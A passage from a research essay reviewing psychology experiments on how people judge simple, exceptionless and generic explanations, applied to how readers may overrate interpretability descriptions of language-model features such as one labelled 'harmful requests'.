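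Ignoring exceptions can also be sensible. As Williams and colleagues point out in the 2013 paper, when observations vary a lot, exceptions can lead people away from a noisy but reliable pattern. But this justifies ignoring exceptions only when they come from noise. Most of the texts that Tian and colleagues' features missed looked just like real examples, so it would be a mistake to dismiss those misses as noise.

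### Exceptions that people can predict

People might dislike exceptions because they lead to wrong predictions. Listing the exceptions would easily fix that problem. "This feature activates on all harmful requests except those about fraud" could allow perfect predictions, just as a pattern without exceptions would. But people might also dislike exceptions because they make an explanation less simple or less general, and listing them wouldn't help with that.

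Kon and Lombrozo tried to separate these two possibilities in a 2017 conference paper, *Explaining Guides Learners Towards Perfect Patterns, Not Perfect Prediction*. They showed people eight imaginary creatures, four that ate flies and four that ate crabs. All the fly-eaters had snouts that pointed up, and all the crab-eaters had snouts that pointed down. A more obvious pattern, that fly-eaters lived on land and crab-eaters lived in water, had two exceptions.

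For half the participants, the two exceptions had nothing useful in common. For the other half, both were newborns, which were green and appeared beside eggs in a nest. Kon and Lombrozo call such exceptions "meaningful" because anyone who noticed the connection could predict every creature's diet from its habitat and age. If people who explain things only want to predict correctly, the participants who saw the newborns should have accepted the habitat rule and stopped looking for another.

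In the first experiment, explaining made people more likely to report the snout rule than writing down their thoughts did (p = 0.03), and the effect did not vary significantly with the type of exception. A second experiment, in which people guessed each creature's diet and received feedback, gave a similar result (p = 0.05).

This evidence is weak, however. Among people who saw meaningful exceptions, explaining had no significant effect in either experiment (p = 0.17 and p = 0.10). The conclusion depends on not detecting a difference between the two types of exception, and a modest sample could easily miss a small difference. Kon and Lombrozo acknowledge that meaningful exceptions may have a small effect on the search.

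They also excluded 124 of 443 people from the first experiment and 61 of 164 from the second, mostly for failing checks of attention and memory. In the first experiment, the same results are significant with or without the exclusions, but in the second, the effect of explaining disappears when the excluded people are included.

The first experiment also included a task closer to reading, in which participants saw all eight creatures and rated, from 1 to 7, ready-made explanations of why four of them ate flies. The snout explanation scored 2.39 points higher than the habitat explanation among people who had seen arbitrary exceptions, but only 1.22 points higher among those who had seen meaningful ones. The habitat explanation had the same wording in both groups and did not mention exceptions. The gap was about half as large when people could see which creatures would be exceptions, which suggests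 that predictability does matter when people judge an explanation.

Participants also disagreed more than the averages show. The standard deviation of the gap between the two ratings was above three points in both groups, so some people in each group must have rated the habitat explanation higher. Those who preferred the snout explanation had a good reason, because it was right about all eight creatures and the habitat explanation was wrong about two.

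Participants also rated a version of the habitat explanation that stated its exceptions. One group's version included the words "with some exceptions", while the other's exempted newly hatched creatures. Comparing the habitat explanation with and without exceptions would bear directly on premise 3, but the paper's analysis covers only the two explanations that were worded the same for both groups.

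It is also unclear whether people preferred the snout rule because it had no exceptions or because it was simpler. It used one feature, whereas the habitat rule needed two to predict every diet. People also tend to prefer explanations with fewer causes, and the preference for the snout rule could be similar.

Kon and Lombrozo's *Seeking Ideal Explanations in a Non-Ideal World* describes a further experiment, from a manuscript then in preparation, that swapped which of the two rules had exceptions. Habitat and age together now predicted every creature's diet, while the rule based on snout direction alone had exceptions. Explaining made people more likely to find both rules, so people who explain do not simply reject a pattern because it has exceptions.

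The main experiment in that paper was larger, with 12 items per set and five kinds of material, including flowers and containers. In one condition the better of two rules fitted all 12 items, and in the other it fitted only ten. Explaining helped people find the better rule in both conditions. When the better rule fitted only ten items, about 15% of explainers found it, compared with about 9% of the others.

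This experiment repeats the basic finding about explaining in a much larger sample of 1,293 people, although Kon and Lombrozo excluded another 1,007. They also collected more data after an initial sample gave inconclusive results about the imperfect rule, which makes a false positive more likely. The proportions barely changed as the sample grew, but the final result was only just significant (p = 0.05). The experiment doesn't address meaningful exceptions, so the 2017 result about them still needs a replication of this size.

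### Explaining the exceptions themselves

Explaining can also make people more responsive to exceptions, although the evidence so far has suggested the opposite. In the second robot experiment from 2010, researchers asked half the participants to concentrate on two typical robots out of the eight, and the other half to concentrate on the two that broke the 75% rule.

Ten of the 60 people who explained the exceptions still gave the 75% rule as the difference between glorps and drents, compared with 22 of the 60 who thought aloud about the same two robots. Williams and Lombrozo have memory data for only some of the participants, but 16 of the 25 tested in the think-aloud group remembered that the rule had exceptions, as did 23 of the 25 tested in the group that explained them. Many people can evidently notice an exception without changing their minds, and having to explain it makes a change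 more likely.

Brockbank and Walker (2022), in *Explanation impacts hypothesis generation, but not evaluation, during learning*, cite studies, including one by Macris and Sobel, in which explaining helped people revise their beliefs when the counterevidence was strong enough. They contrast these with studies in which explaining made people less attentive to counterevidence.

Something besides the strength of the evidence probably matters too. The robots that broke the 75% rule fitted the 100% rule, so people who asked why those robots were exceptions could discover a rule that covered every robot. People who asked the same about the vehicles that broke the climate pattern could find only the vehicles' individual colours. If this is the important difference, explaining an exception should help most when a broader pattern accounts for it.

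Some exceptions to feature descriptions follow a pattern. A researcher who asks why a feature missed a case may find that a narrower feature has absorbed that case, and she can then write a better description. But when a miss has no such pattern, trying to explain it could keep her attached to a description she should abandon.

### Producing an explanation and reading one

In nearly all of these experiments, the people who explained had to come up with the explanation themselves. Someone who reads "this feature responds to harmful requests" is given an explanation that another person or a language model wrote. *Inference to the Best Explanation (IBE) Versus Explaining for the Best Inference* (Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2015) separates the benefits of having a true explanation from those of the process of explaining. Most of the effects above come from the process, so they may not occur in readers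 at all.

In a 2016 review, Lombrozo argues that people apply the same standards when they infer that the best explanation is true as when they learn by explaining, and that this can lead to systematic errors. If she is right, a preference for broad and simple patterns should affect how people judge explanations as well as which ones they think of.

Brockbank and Walker tested these two effects separately. They showed 86 students a series of fishing lures, each made of two stacked shapes, and told them which ones had caught fish. The lures that worked all had a pointy shape at the bottom. After each lure, half the students explained the result and the other half described the lure. When asked for the best rule, 51.2% of the explainers gave a correct one, compared with 18.6% of the describers.

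The students then rated six ready-made rules. Both groups gave the pointy-shape rule near-maximum scores, and whether the groups differed significantly depended on the statistical test. Brockbank and Walker therefore ran a second experiment with 164 students, who rated rules on a scale from 1 to 100 without having to state one first. The explainers gave the pointy-shape rule an average of 81.1 and the describers gave it 84.9. The groups' ratings did not differ significantly for this rule or for any of the other seven. Explaining helped people think of the rule but had no detectable effect on how good they thought it was.

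Both groups preferred the pointy-shape rule to a clumsier one, which said that a lure would work if it had "a yellow shape or a diamond on the bottom". The clumsier rule scored only 62 to 64, although the researchers had designed it to fit all eight results. A bias towards simple patterns could explain the low score, but so could the rule's ambiguous wording, which on one reading fits only seven results. A simple rule may also be more likely to hold for new lures, in which case the preference would be justified.

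The ratings of the remaining rules suggest that people took exceptions into account. Three miscellaneous rules fitted 25%, 50% and 75% of the results, and their average ratings rose in that order. Two broad rules fitted 75% of the results and had plausible reasons behind them, such as bright colours being easier to see under water, but they had obvious exceptions and scored only about 38 to 45.

But these students could see all eight results while they rated the rules, just as Kon and Lombrozo's participants could see all eight creatures. Readers of a feature description see at best the activating texts it was based on. A reader could weigh those texts as sensibly as the students weighed their results and still overrate the description, because she would see nothing that counts against it. The choice of examples would then cause her mistake, even if she had no special preference for patterns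 without exceptions.

Brockbank and Walker also leave open whether explaining affects judgement when evaluation is harder or when the explanation comes from someone else, such as a teacher. Both conditions are common in interpretability. They mention an earlier study in which people who explained were better at applying an unfamiliar statistical method, even when they had received the correct procedure in advance. Explaining seems to have improved people's judgement there.

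Writing the description is the task most like these experiments, because the writer has to work out what a set of excerpts has in common. A writer who behaves like the explainers will look for one broad pattern and may pay too little attention to texts that don't fit it. That would help explain premise 2, that reports often omit exceptions, but it would be little evidence about whether readers overrate the result. When a language model writes the description, we can't tell from experiments on people whether it has the same tendency.

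## When simplicity is evidence for an explanation

A reader who favours simple explanations is using good evidence if such explanations are true more often, so the preference is not always a bias. How good the evidence is depends on the kind of simplicity.

### Four kinds of simplicity

An explanation can be simple in having few causes, short wording, few exceptions or broad scope, and these often go together. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, a study of AI symptom-checking apps, describes an experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall in which people judged explanations for why a woman had gained weight and felt tired and nauseous. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising, had mononucleosis and had a stomach virus. Pregnancy is one cause instead of three, takes fewer words to state and covers all the symptoms by itself,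 so the experiment can't show which of these properties people preferred.

The participants in Read and Marcus-Newhall's study may have preferred the single cause because it was more probable, without caring about simplicity at all. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, points out that having three separate conditions at once is also less likely than having one. When Read and Marcus-Newhall asked people how probable each condition was, the three together came out less probable than the single cause in every scenario.

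A feature description can easily be simple in some of the four ways but not in others. For example, "Responds to harmful requests" is short and broad but may have many exceptions, while "Responds to requests for help making nerve agents" is longer and narrower but may have none. The number of causes is rarely relevant, since a feature description only covers when the feature activates. But most experiments on simplicity measure it by the number of causes, so they are less direct evidence about premise 3 than the experiments on exceptionless rules.

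### Why simple explanations are often more probable

The usual case for simplicity starts with prior probability, the probability of an explanation before one looks at the data. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, give the example of a plane crash. Either the landing system failed (A), or the wings and the engine both failed (B and C). Bayes' theorem compares the two explanations:

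P(A | data) / P(B and C | data) = [P(A) / P(B and C)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B and C)]

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how well the explanations fit the data. If each failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the failures are independent, the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 for A. If a crash is certain under both explanations, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1,000 to 1.

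Now suppose witnesses saw black smoke coming from the engine. If a crash with smoke has a probability of 1 in 10,000 given A, but is certain given B and C, the odds of A against B and C become 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10. The complex explanation is now ten times as likely as the simple one, which shows that enough evidence can overcome a high prior.

Complex explanations are also prone to overfitting, which means fitting accidents of the particular data. A curve that passes through every point on a graph fits the measurement errors too, so it often predicts the next point worse than a smoother curve would.

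A third argument treats explanation as compression. Under minimum description length, one of the formal methods Lombrozo mentions, the best hypothesis minimizes the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the number needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known. Each extra bit in the hypothesis halves its prior probability. An exception is therefore worth stating only if it saves more bits in the data than it adds to the hypothesis.

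### How much evidence people need

To find out how people weigh simplicity against probability, Lombrozo asked students to diagnose Treda, an alien with sore minttels and purple spots. One disease always caused both symptoms, and two others each caused a different one. When the students didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. That choice is reasonable if the diseases are about equally rare.

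In the next experiment, 144 students therefore learned how many aliens out of 750 had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that caused both symptoms, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, an alien has about a 7% chance of having the first (50/750) and a 67% chance of having both of the others (610/750 × 620/750). The pair is ten times as likely, yet over a third of the students who saw these numbers chose the single disease.

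Lombrozo used eight different sets of numbers and fitted a curve to the choices:

ln(odds of choosing the single disease) = *a* + *b* × ln(*r*)

Here *r* is the probability of the single disease divided by the probability of the pair. If the students as a group had chosen each explanation in proportion to its probability, *a* would be 0 and *b* would be 1. The estimate of *b* was 0.8, not significantly different from 1, so they gave the probabilities roughly the right weight. But *a* was 1.3, so they chose as if the single disease had a prior probability of 79%, about four times that of the pair (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 6 times).

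The figure of four is for a group, and it treats the share of students who chose an explanation as the group's confidence in it. About one student in eight may also have misread "never causes purple spots" to mean that the disease prevents them, but leaving those students out lowers the prior only to 76%. The students were also asked which explanation was most satisfying. When Lombrozo asked another group which was most likely, at odds of 3 to 2 for the pair, 46% chose the single disease, compared with 61% for "most satisfying". The difference wasn't significant, but the groups were small.

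The preference mostly disappeared when students didn't have to work out the probability of the pair themselves. In a version with the same odds of 3 to 2, Lombrozo told them that about 73 aliens had both diseases and 50 had the single one. Only 17% then chose the single disease. So people seem to rely on simplicity when they don't know the probabilities, and they can stop when someone supplies them. Readers of a feature description that doesn't report recall are still missing this kind of information.

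Choosing the simple explanation also affected how common people remembered the disease being. In another experiment, 108 students watched aliens test positive or negative for each disease instead of reading the totals. About 7% of the aliens had the single disease that caused both symptoms. When the pair of diseases was twice as likely as the single disease, students who chose the single disease later estimated its frequency at 19%, while those who chose the pair estimated it at 8%. When the pair was ten times as likely, the estimates were 29% and 10%. The second difference was not statistically significant on its own, but the two results combined were.

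People may choose a simple explanation because they have already misremembered the evidence in its favour. To test this, Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, asked some people to explain before estimating frequencies and others to estimate first. When the data did not favour the simpler explanation, people who chose it exaggerated its support more if they had explained first. Explaining therefore seems to cause some of the distortion. If the same happens with interpretability reports, a reader who accepts a simple description may later remember the evidence for it as stronger than it was.

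### When people prefer more complex explanations

Pacer and Lombrozo also found that people prefer explanations that leave fewer causes unexplained, even when those explanations involve more causes in total. In their first experiment, some people chose whether the two diseases behind an alien's symptoms had arisen independently or had both been caused by a third. The second explanation involves more diseases but leaves only one unexplained, and 83% preferred it. Other people chose between one disease alone and the same disease caused by another. Both of these explanations leave one cause unexplained, and the choices split fairly evenly.

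A larger experiment showed people 120 aliens and varied how often the diseases occurred together. People behaved as if the explanation with fewer unexplained causes had a prior probability of 69%. The preference was stronger when the third disease nearly always led to the other two. This fits Pacer and Lombrozo's suggestion that people like such explanations because the explanations compress information useful for predicting and intervening. In both experiments, about half of those recruited failed the reading checks and were excluded from the analysis.

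By this standard, a longer account of a feature could seem simpler. Suppose a feature fails to activate on requests about hacking, fraud and weapons. Listing these exceptions leaves all three unexplained. Adding that narrower features have absorbed them makes the account longer but leaves only one thing unexplained. It is not known whether readers would prefer the longer account, because participants in these experiments did not read about features.

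Johnson and colleagues argue that people use simplicity and complexity as opposing cues. They asked some people whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one disease that could cause two symptoms, or two diseases that could cause one each. They asked others whether an elf with the one disease or an elf with the two diseases was more likely to develop both symptoms. On a scale from −5 (the simple explanation) to 5 (the complex one), the averages were −2.2 for the first question and 1.4 for the second. People thought the simple explanation was more likely before considering the symptoms, but the complex one fitted the symptoms better.

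If that is right, the preference for simplicity should weaken when causes don't always produce their effects, because fit then becomes uncertain. Johnson and colleagues found that it did. The average preference for the simple explanation was 3.8 points when diseases always caused their symptoms and between 2.5 and 3.0 points when they did so only some of the time, even though the percentages were chosen so that both explanations fitted about equally well. The preference was also weaker for social events than for physical ones, with clocks, robots and other artefacts in between. Nobody knows where readers would place a language model, which is an artefact but also holds conversations.

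People can err towards complexity. Johnson and colleagues cite their own earlier experiments, in which participants picked a curve to describe points on a graph. Participants tended to choose curves that were too complex, and they believed that complex curves passed closer to the points even when they did not.

More realistic questions may also call for more complex answers. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) describes a study by Zemla and colleagues in which people were asked questions such as why China's population was still growing under the one-child policy, and preferred answers that gave more reasons. Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. They told 286 people about a successful university, a failing employee and similar cases, giving either one detail or three. On a nine-point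 scale, people expected a satisfying explanation to have a complexity of 5.6 after three details and 5.0 after one. The difference is small, and it may not be a bias, since three facts take more explaining than one.

*Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* also reports that the preference for simple explanations depends on the case. Its 544 participants strongly preferred one cause to two when explaining two independent effects. The preference was modest when the two causes worked together to produce a single effect, and in a third arrangement participants preferred two causes.

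Another bias can work against broad explanations. Suppose one disease causes a rash and a fever, another causes only a rash, and both are equally common. A patient has a rash, and nobody has taken her temperature. The two diseases are equally likely, but people tend to favour the one that would not also cause a fever. Johnson and colleagues cite Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2011) for this kind of biased inference about unseen evidence. A reader with this bias might prefer the description "requests about weapons" to "harmful requests" if she had seen only weapons examples. Her reason for doubting the broader description would be poor, but the doubt could still keep her from overrating it.

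These results make it hard to predict how readers of interpretability reports will respond. Many people favor explanations with few unexplained causes, but how strongly they do so varies with the subject, the question and the information available. None of the experiments shows that people give a sentence too much credit for leaving out its exceptions.

### Twenty examples and a missing subgroup

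Bayes' theorem also shows how much credit such a sentence deserves. Suppose that 5% of harmful requests are about fraud, and compare two descriptions of a feature:

- S: the feature activates on all harmful requests.
- Q: the feature activates on all harmful requests except those about fraud.

A reader sees twenty activating examples, and none is about fraud. Assume that someone drew them independently and at random from all the harmful requests that activate the feature. If Q is true, there was no chance of drawing a fraud request. If S is true, each example had a 95% chance of being about something else, so the chance of seeing no fraud in twenty examples was 0.95^20, or about 36%. The examples therefore favour Q by a factor of

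1 / 0.95^20 ≈ 2.8

Suppose the reader began with odds of 4 to 1 for S, a figure borrowed from Lombrozo for illustration. Her odds should fall to 4/2.8, or about 1.4 to 1, and her confidence in S from 80% to 59%. She is still right to think S is more likely, but if she stays at 80% because all twenty examples fit S, she is overconfident by 21 points. Q would become more likely than S after 28 examples without fraud.

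The result depends heavily on how her examples were chosen. If someone had picked twenty harmful requests without regard to whether they activated the feature, and found that all twenty did and none was about fraud, that outcome would be equally probable under S and Q, so the odds would stay at 4 to 1. Researchers usually show the examples that activate the feature most strongly. Because fraud requests might activate it only weakly and miss the top twenty even if S is true, their absence is weaker evidence for Q.

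It also matters whether the reader had fraud in mind beforehand. Suppose harmful requests fall into twenty equal subgroups, and she gives S a probability of 80% and each subgroup a 1% chance of being the only exception. If S is true, twenty random examples will miss about seven subgroups on average. The subgroups that appear are ruled out as exceptions, and each missing one becomes 2.8 times as plausible an exception relative to S. The seven missing subgroups then have a combined weight of 7 × 1 × 2.8, or about 20, against 80 for S. S is still favored by about 4 to 1 over all of them together, and by nearly 29 to 1 over the claim that fraud in particular is the exception, so adding "except fraud" because the sample contained none would be overfitting.

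The starting odds of 4 to 1 also need a justification, and the plane crash argument isn't one. Two parts failing is less likely than one part failing because two things have to go wrong. But S and Q each make two claims, one about fraud requests and one about all other requests, so neither requires more claims to be true. S is more probable than Q only if features usually treat a subgroup the same way as the rest of its category. Researchers can measure whether they do, but feature absorption is a reason to doubt it for any subgroup specific enough to have its own feature.

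Testing the feature on one fraud request is far more informative than any of these calculations, because the result refutes Q if the feature activates and S if it doesn't.

### Judging accuracy and simplicity together

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the philosophical case for simplicity to interpretability in their Explanatory Virtues Framework. They call a property of an explanation a virtue if it makes the explanation more likely to be true, and a value if researchers in fact prize it. In these terms, Premise 3 could be restated as the claim that readers value the exceptionless form more than its virtue warrants.

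The framework counts simplicity among the most important virtues and gives three ways to measure it. Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation. Conciseness is its length in bits, given what the reader already knows. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that could produce it. Lower is better for all three, but they can rank the same explanations differently.

Sparse autoencoders show why the choice of simplicity measure matters. Researchers usually measure their simplicity by the number of active features, a kind of parsimony that doesn't depend on how many features there are to choose from. But identifying one feature takes about 16 bits if there are 65,000 and about 20 if there are a million, so a larger autoencoder can use equally few features and still give a longer description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that replacing the count with description length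 helped researchers choose a size in a principled way and avoid unwanted splitting of features into narrower ones.

The framework also includes a test for whether an explanation is "hard to vary", an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. It gives an explanation *E* the score

log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

Acc(*E*) is the probability of the observed data given the explanation, and *k*(*E*) is a measure of its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. In the fraud example, prior odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a two-bit penalty for adding the words "except those about fraud". Adding them improves the fit to the twenty examples by only about 1.5 bits, so the edit does not yet raise the score.

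It is easy to improve either half of this score by making the other worse. A complete list of a model's weights is a perfectly accurate account of its computation, but nobody can understand it. A vague claim such as "the model is processing text" is easy to understand but explains little of the computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want researchers to compare explanations on both accuracy and simplicity, using a Pareto curve. An explanation is on the curve if no other is at least as good on both measures and better on one. S and Q could both be on it, since S is shorter and Q may be more accurate. A reader who sees only that S is short can't tell how much accuracy she is giving up.

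A method called compact proofs measures both how well an explanation captures a model and how simple the explanation is. Researchers use the explanation to prove that the model's accuracy on some task is at least a certain figure. The explanation captures the model better if that figure is closer to the real accuracy, and it is simpler if the proof needs less computation. Running the model on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. A good explanation reduces the computation while keeping the proven figure close to the real one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the approach is promising, but nobody yet knows how to use it to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

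They also acknowledge that interpretability has no agreed measure of simplicity. The link between simplicity and truth comes from the philosophy of science, not from a count of how often simple explanations of neural networks turn out to be right. Such a count would be better evidence for the prior in the fraud example than philosophy or how people diagnose aliens.

### What short descriptions are good for

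A simple explanation can be worth giving even if its simplicity is poor evidence of its truth. Miller's 2018 review of explanation suggested that simpler explanations may be more useful for establishing trust, because people are more likely to understand and accept them. This is sensible if the explanation is accurate and the main risk is that people will ignore it. But acceptance is a poor goal when an explanation has serious exceptions, because readers who accept it will be more confident than they should be.

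Helping people predict what a system will do is a better goal, and the case for simplicity is stronger here. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. Each person saw a feed of political posts that one of the algorithms had ranked, with no description of how it worked, and then predicted which of two new posts that algorithm would rank higher.

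Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict an algorithm's output well only if the algorithm met three conditions. Its concept had to be available (people would readily think of it) and compact (they could hold it in mind as a single idea), and the algorithm had to be aligned with people (it applied the concept as they would). Predictions were most accurate for algorithms that met all three conditions and near chance for those that failed any. People could predict some algorithms that relied on large language models but not some that merely counted words.

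So people predict better when the concept is simple, even if the machinery behind it is very complicated. "Harmful requests" is a good description by the first two standards because it is a single familiar idea. A full list of the feature's exceptions might be more accurate but too long to use. This is an argument for short descriptions, although the people in this experiment worked out the concept from examples rather than reading a description.

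Exceptions cause trouble for the alignment between a feature and the reader's own concepts. If a feature described as "harmful requests" stays inactive on fraud, a reader who relies on her own idea of a harmful request will predict those cases wrongly, because the description doesn't mention the exception. "Harmful requests except fraud" would probably serve her better, since it combines two familiar ideas.

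## What readers infer beyond what an explanation says

Readers of the explanation "this feature responds to harmful requests" have to decide for themselves how often the feature responds. They may also form beliefs about things the explanation doesn't cover, such as whether the feature makes the model refuse. If they infer more than the evidence supports, they overrate the explanation, even if they have no particular preference for simple patterns.

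### Feature descriptions as generic statements

Most of the generics that psychologists study are about kinds, as in "Tigers are striped". *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) contrasts them with specific statements, such as "This tiger is striped", and quantified ones, such as "Most tigers are striped". "This feature represents harmful requests" generalises over requests, even though its subject is a single feature, as in a specific statement. We can reword it as "harmful requests activate this feature", which has a kind as its subject and no quantifier, so it is a generic in the same sense as "Tigers are striped".

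We could also reword the description as "inputs that activate this feature are harmful requests". This is a generic statement about precision, while "harmful requests activate this feature" is a generic statement about recall. In the earlier example of 1,000 inputs, precision was 75% and recall was 60%. The original description doesn't make clear which statement the team means, and a reader could easily accept both.

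People don't judge a generic statement only by how many cases fit it. Cella and colleagues point out that "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true and "Ducks are female" sounds false, although there are more female ducks than egg-laying ones. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" also sounds true, although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it. A team can therefore honestly describe a feature with a generic statement even if the feature has exceptions, but the description can still mislead readers who infer that exceptions are rare.

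### From a generic to a percentage

In *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*, Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) compared what people infer from a generic statement with what they require before accepting one. Some participants read a statement about an imaginary animal, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", and estimated the percentage of lorches with purple feathers. Others were told that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches had purple feathers, and judged whether the generic statement was true.

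People who read a generic statement about animals estimated, on average, that about 95% of the animals had the property. When people judged whether the statement was true, the average share of animals with the property at which they accepted it was about 70%, and many accepted it when only a minority had the property. Statements with "most" showed no such gap between what people inferred and what they accepted as sufficient. In four later studies with 665 people, Cella and colleagues found equally large gaps for generics about animals and about groups of people.

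This suggests that readers can overrate a description even when no one is being dishonest. For example, a researcher could find that a feature activates on 70% of harmful requests and write that it "responds to harmful requests", and a reader could take this to mean that it activates on 95% of them.

Reuter, Neufeld and Del Pinal, in *Asymmetry Effects in Generic and Quantified Generalizations*, argue that the 70% figure is misleading because it averages all the levels at which people said "true", so it is higher than the lowest level they would accept. For example, someone who accepts a statement at 50%, 70% and 90% gets a score of 70%. The same method would give "at least one lorch has purple feathers" a score of 50%, although a single lorch would make it true.

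Reuter and colleagues asked one group for the minimum percentage that would make a statement true, and another group for the percentage they would infer from it. Among the 114 people whose answers they analysed, the inferred percentage was about 10 points above the minimum for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically". The difference was not significant for generics. In a second experiment, with 104 people and more alarming statements such as "Lorches have deadly red feathers", it was significant for generics too.

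So generics may not be unusual in suggesting more than they strictly require. But people still infer very high percentages from generics, which is the finding that matters most for premise 3. In Reuter and colleagues' experiments, people inferred higher percentages from generics than from statements with "most", "usually" or "typically". A reader would probably expect fewer exceptions from "responds to harmful requests" than from "usually responds to harmful requests".

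Tian and colleagues measured an average sensitivity of 0.85 to 0.87 in Google's autoencoders with a million features. If recall were equally high, a reader who inferred 95% recall from every feature description would be about eight to ten points too confident on average. Recall is probably lower for many written labels, which would make her error larger. She would be at least 45 points too confident about a small minority of features, the 82 well-described ones with a sensitivity of 0.5 or less.

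However, people who know something about a subject may not infer 95%. Cella and colleagues describe a theory by Tessler and Goodman in which a listener takes a generic to mean that the percentage is above some threshold. The generic doesn't specify the threshold, so she relies on what she already believes. If *x* is the share of harmful requests that activate the feature, and every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance that *x* is above the threshold is simply *x*. Bayes' theorem then gives

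P(*x* | generic) ∝ *x* × P(*x*)

P(*x*) is the probability the reader gave to the share *x* before reading the description. Suppose one reader thinks a feature activates on either 95% of the requests of a given kind or none of them. The generic statement rules out "none", so she concludes 95%. Suppose another reader, an engineer who has seen many unreliable features, considers every share from 0 to 1 equally likely. Her average estimate starts at 50%, and the generic statement raises it only to about 67%. Both readers understand the statement in the same way, but they draw different conclusions because they started with different expectations.

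People expect animals of one species to look alike, which may be why they infer such high percentages about lorches. Nobody seems to have measured what readers expect of a model's features.

The word "harmful" might make a feature description easier to accept. Cimpian and colleagues found that people accepted generics about dangerous or distinctive properties more readily than generics about neutral ones. *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences* (Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz, 2024) also reports an effect of danger in three preregistered experiments, but concludes that earlier work may have overestimated its size. Reuter and colleagues found no clear evidence of this effect. It may not carry over to feature descriptions at all, because there the danger belongs to the requests rather than the feature.

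### Exceptions that count for more

Readers who see exceptions may treat some differently from others. In *The role of exceptions in children's and adults' judgments about generic statements*, Simmons and Gelman (2025) gave people statements such as "Wugs have blue horns" along with six wugs, only some of which had blue horns. The others had either red horns or no horns. Adults were less likely to accept the statement when the exceptions had red horns than when they had none. Children aged 5 to 11 showed the same preference, which appeared again in a further study with a more sensitive task.

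A wug with no horns and a wug with red horns both lack blue horns, so they lower the percentage of wugs with blue horns equally. People may have a sensible reason for treating them differently, since a hornless wug might be young or injured. But treating them differently could matter for feature descriptions, where most exceptions are absences. When a feature misses a request about fraud, it stays inactive, and readers might give that miss too little weight.

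A case of feature absorption looks more like a wug with red horns, because a narrower feature activates in place of the general one. A report that names the narrower feature might lower readers' confidence more than one that only lists the missed request. This is conjecture, but it would be easy to test by giving two groups of readers different reports of the same misses, one that names the narrower features and one that doesn't.

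### How often reports use generics

Reports often state explanations in a form that shows no exceptions. The best count comes from psychology. In *Generic language in scientific communication*, DeJesus, Callanan and colleagues (2019) examined 1,149 psychology articles and found that 89% described results with generics. In a UC Santa Cruz (2019) news article, Callanan contrasts "What the 5-year-olds in this study did" with the generic "What 5-year-olds do". Only the second implies that all children behave the same way, although most child development research is on white, middle-class children.

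An article counted towards the 89% if it contained at least one generic, even if it gave exact percentages two sentences later, so the figure doesn't mean that psychologists hid exceptions in 89% of articles. DeJesus and colleagues also found that 73% of the articles never mentioned the participants' race, which suggests that many readers would not have found the relevant limits elsewhere in the text.

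Nobody appears to have published a similar count for interpretability papers, so premise 2 is plausible for interpretability but unproven. Feature labels are so short that almost all of them would probably count as generics, so a useful count would also have to include whether recall figures or known misses appear near each label.

Writers may generalise without intending to. In *Generalization Bias in Science*, Peters, Krauss and Braganza (2022) argue that scientists automatically tend to extend results from the cases they studied to a wider group, even when the evidence doesn't justify it and they could have avoided it.

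Part of their argument is that nobody can work out the exact scope of a claim. In a population of *P* people, each person could be inside or outside the scope, so there are 2^*P* possible scopes. For 100 people, that is more than 10^30. A scientist can simplify by considering only *k* yes-or-no characteristics, which divide the population into 2^*k* groups. Three characteristics give eight groups and 256 possible scopes, but five give 32 groups and over four billion. The scientist has to ignore most of the characteristics that might matter, and any relevant one she ignores makes her claim too broad.

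A researcher who wanted to know exactly which harmful requests activate a feature would face the same problem, because the requests' language, length, topic, politeness and use of role-play could all make a difference. But she could still test 100 randomly chosen harmful requests and report that 60 activated the feature, without knowing what distinguishes the other 40. So although limited brainpower explains why she can't state every exception, it doesn't explain why she would leave out the rate.

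Peters and colleagues' evidence for an actual bias comes partly from an experiment by Sutherland and colleagues in which people tried to memorise statements about imaginary animals. On average, participants misremembered 63.5% of the statements with "many" as generics, and they made the opposite mistake significantly less often. Giving them another mental task at the same time made no significant difference, which suggests the tendency is automatic. If readers of interpretability reports do the same, someone who reads "activates on many harmful requests" may later remember "activates on harmful requests".

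Peters and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence has limits. The participants were all Western and the animals were imaginary. People also tend to keep their stereotypes after meeting many individuals who don't fit them, which shouldn't happen if people automatically generalise from whatever they see.

Language models write many feature descriptions, and they also seem to use generics often. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), cited in *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), found that language models often replaced qualified claims with generics when summarising scientific texts. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues asked people and two 2025 models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, how to report a statistically significant finding with a medium effect. ChatGPT-5 chose a plain generic 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. DeepSeek mostly chose "this study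 suggests", as people did.

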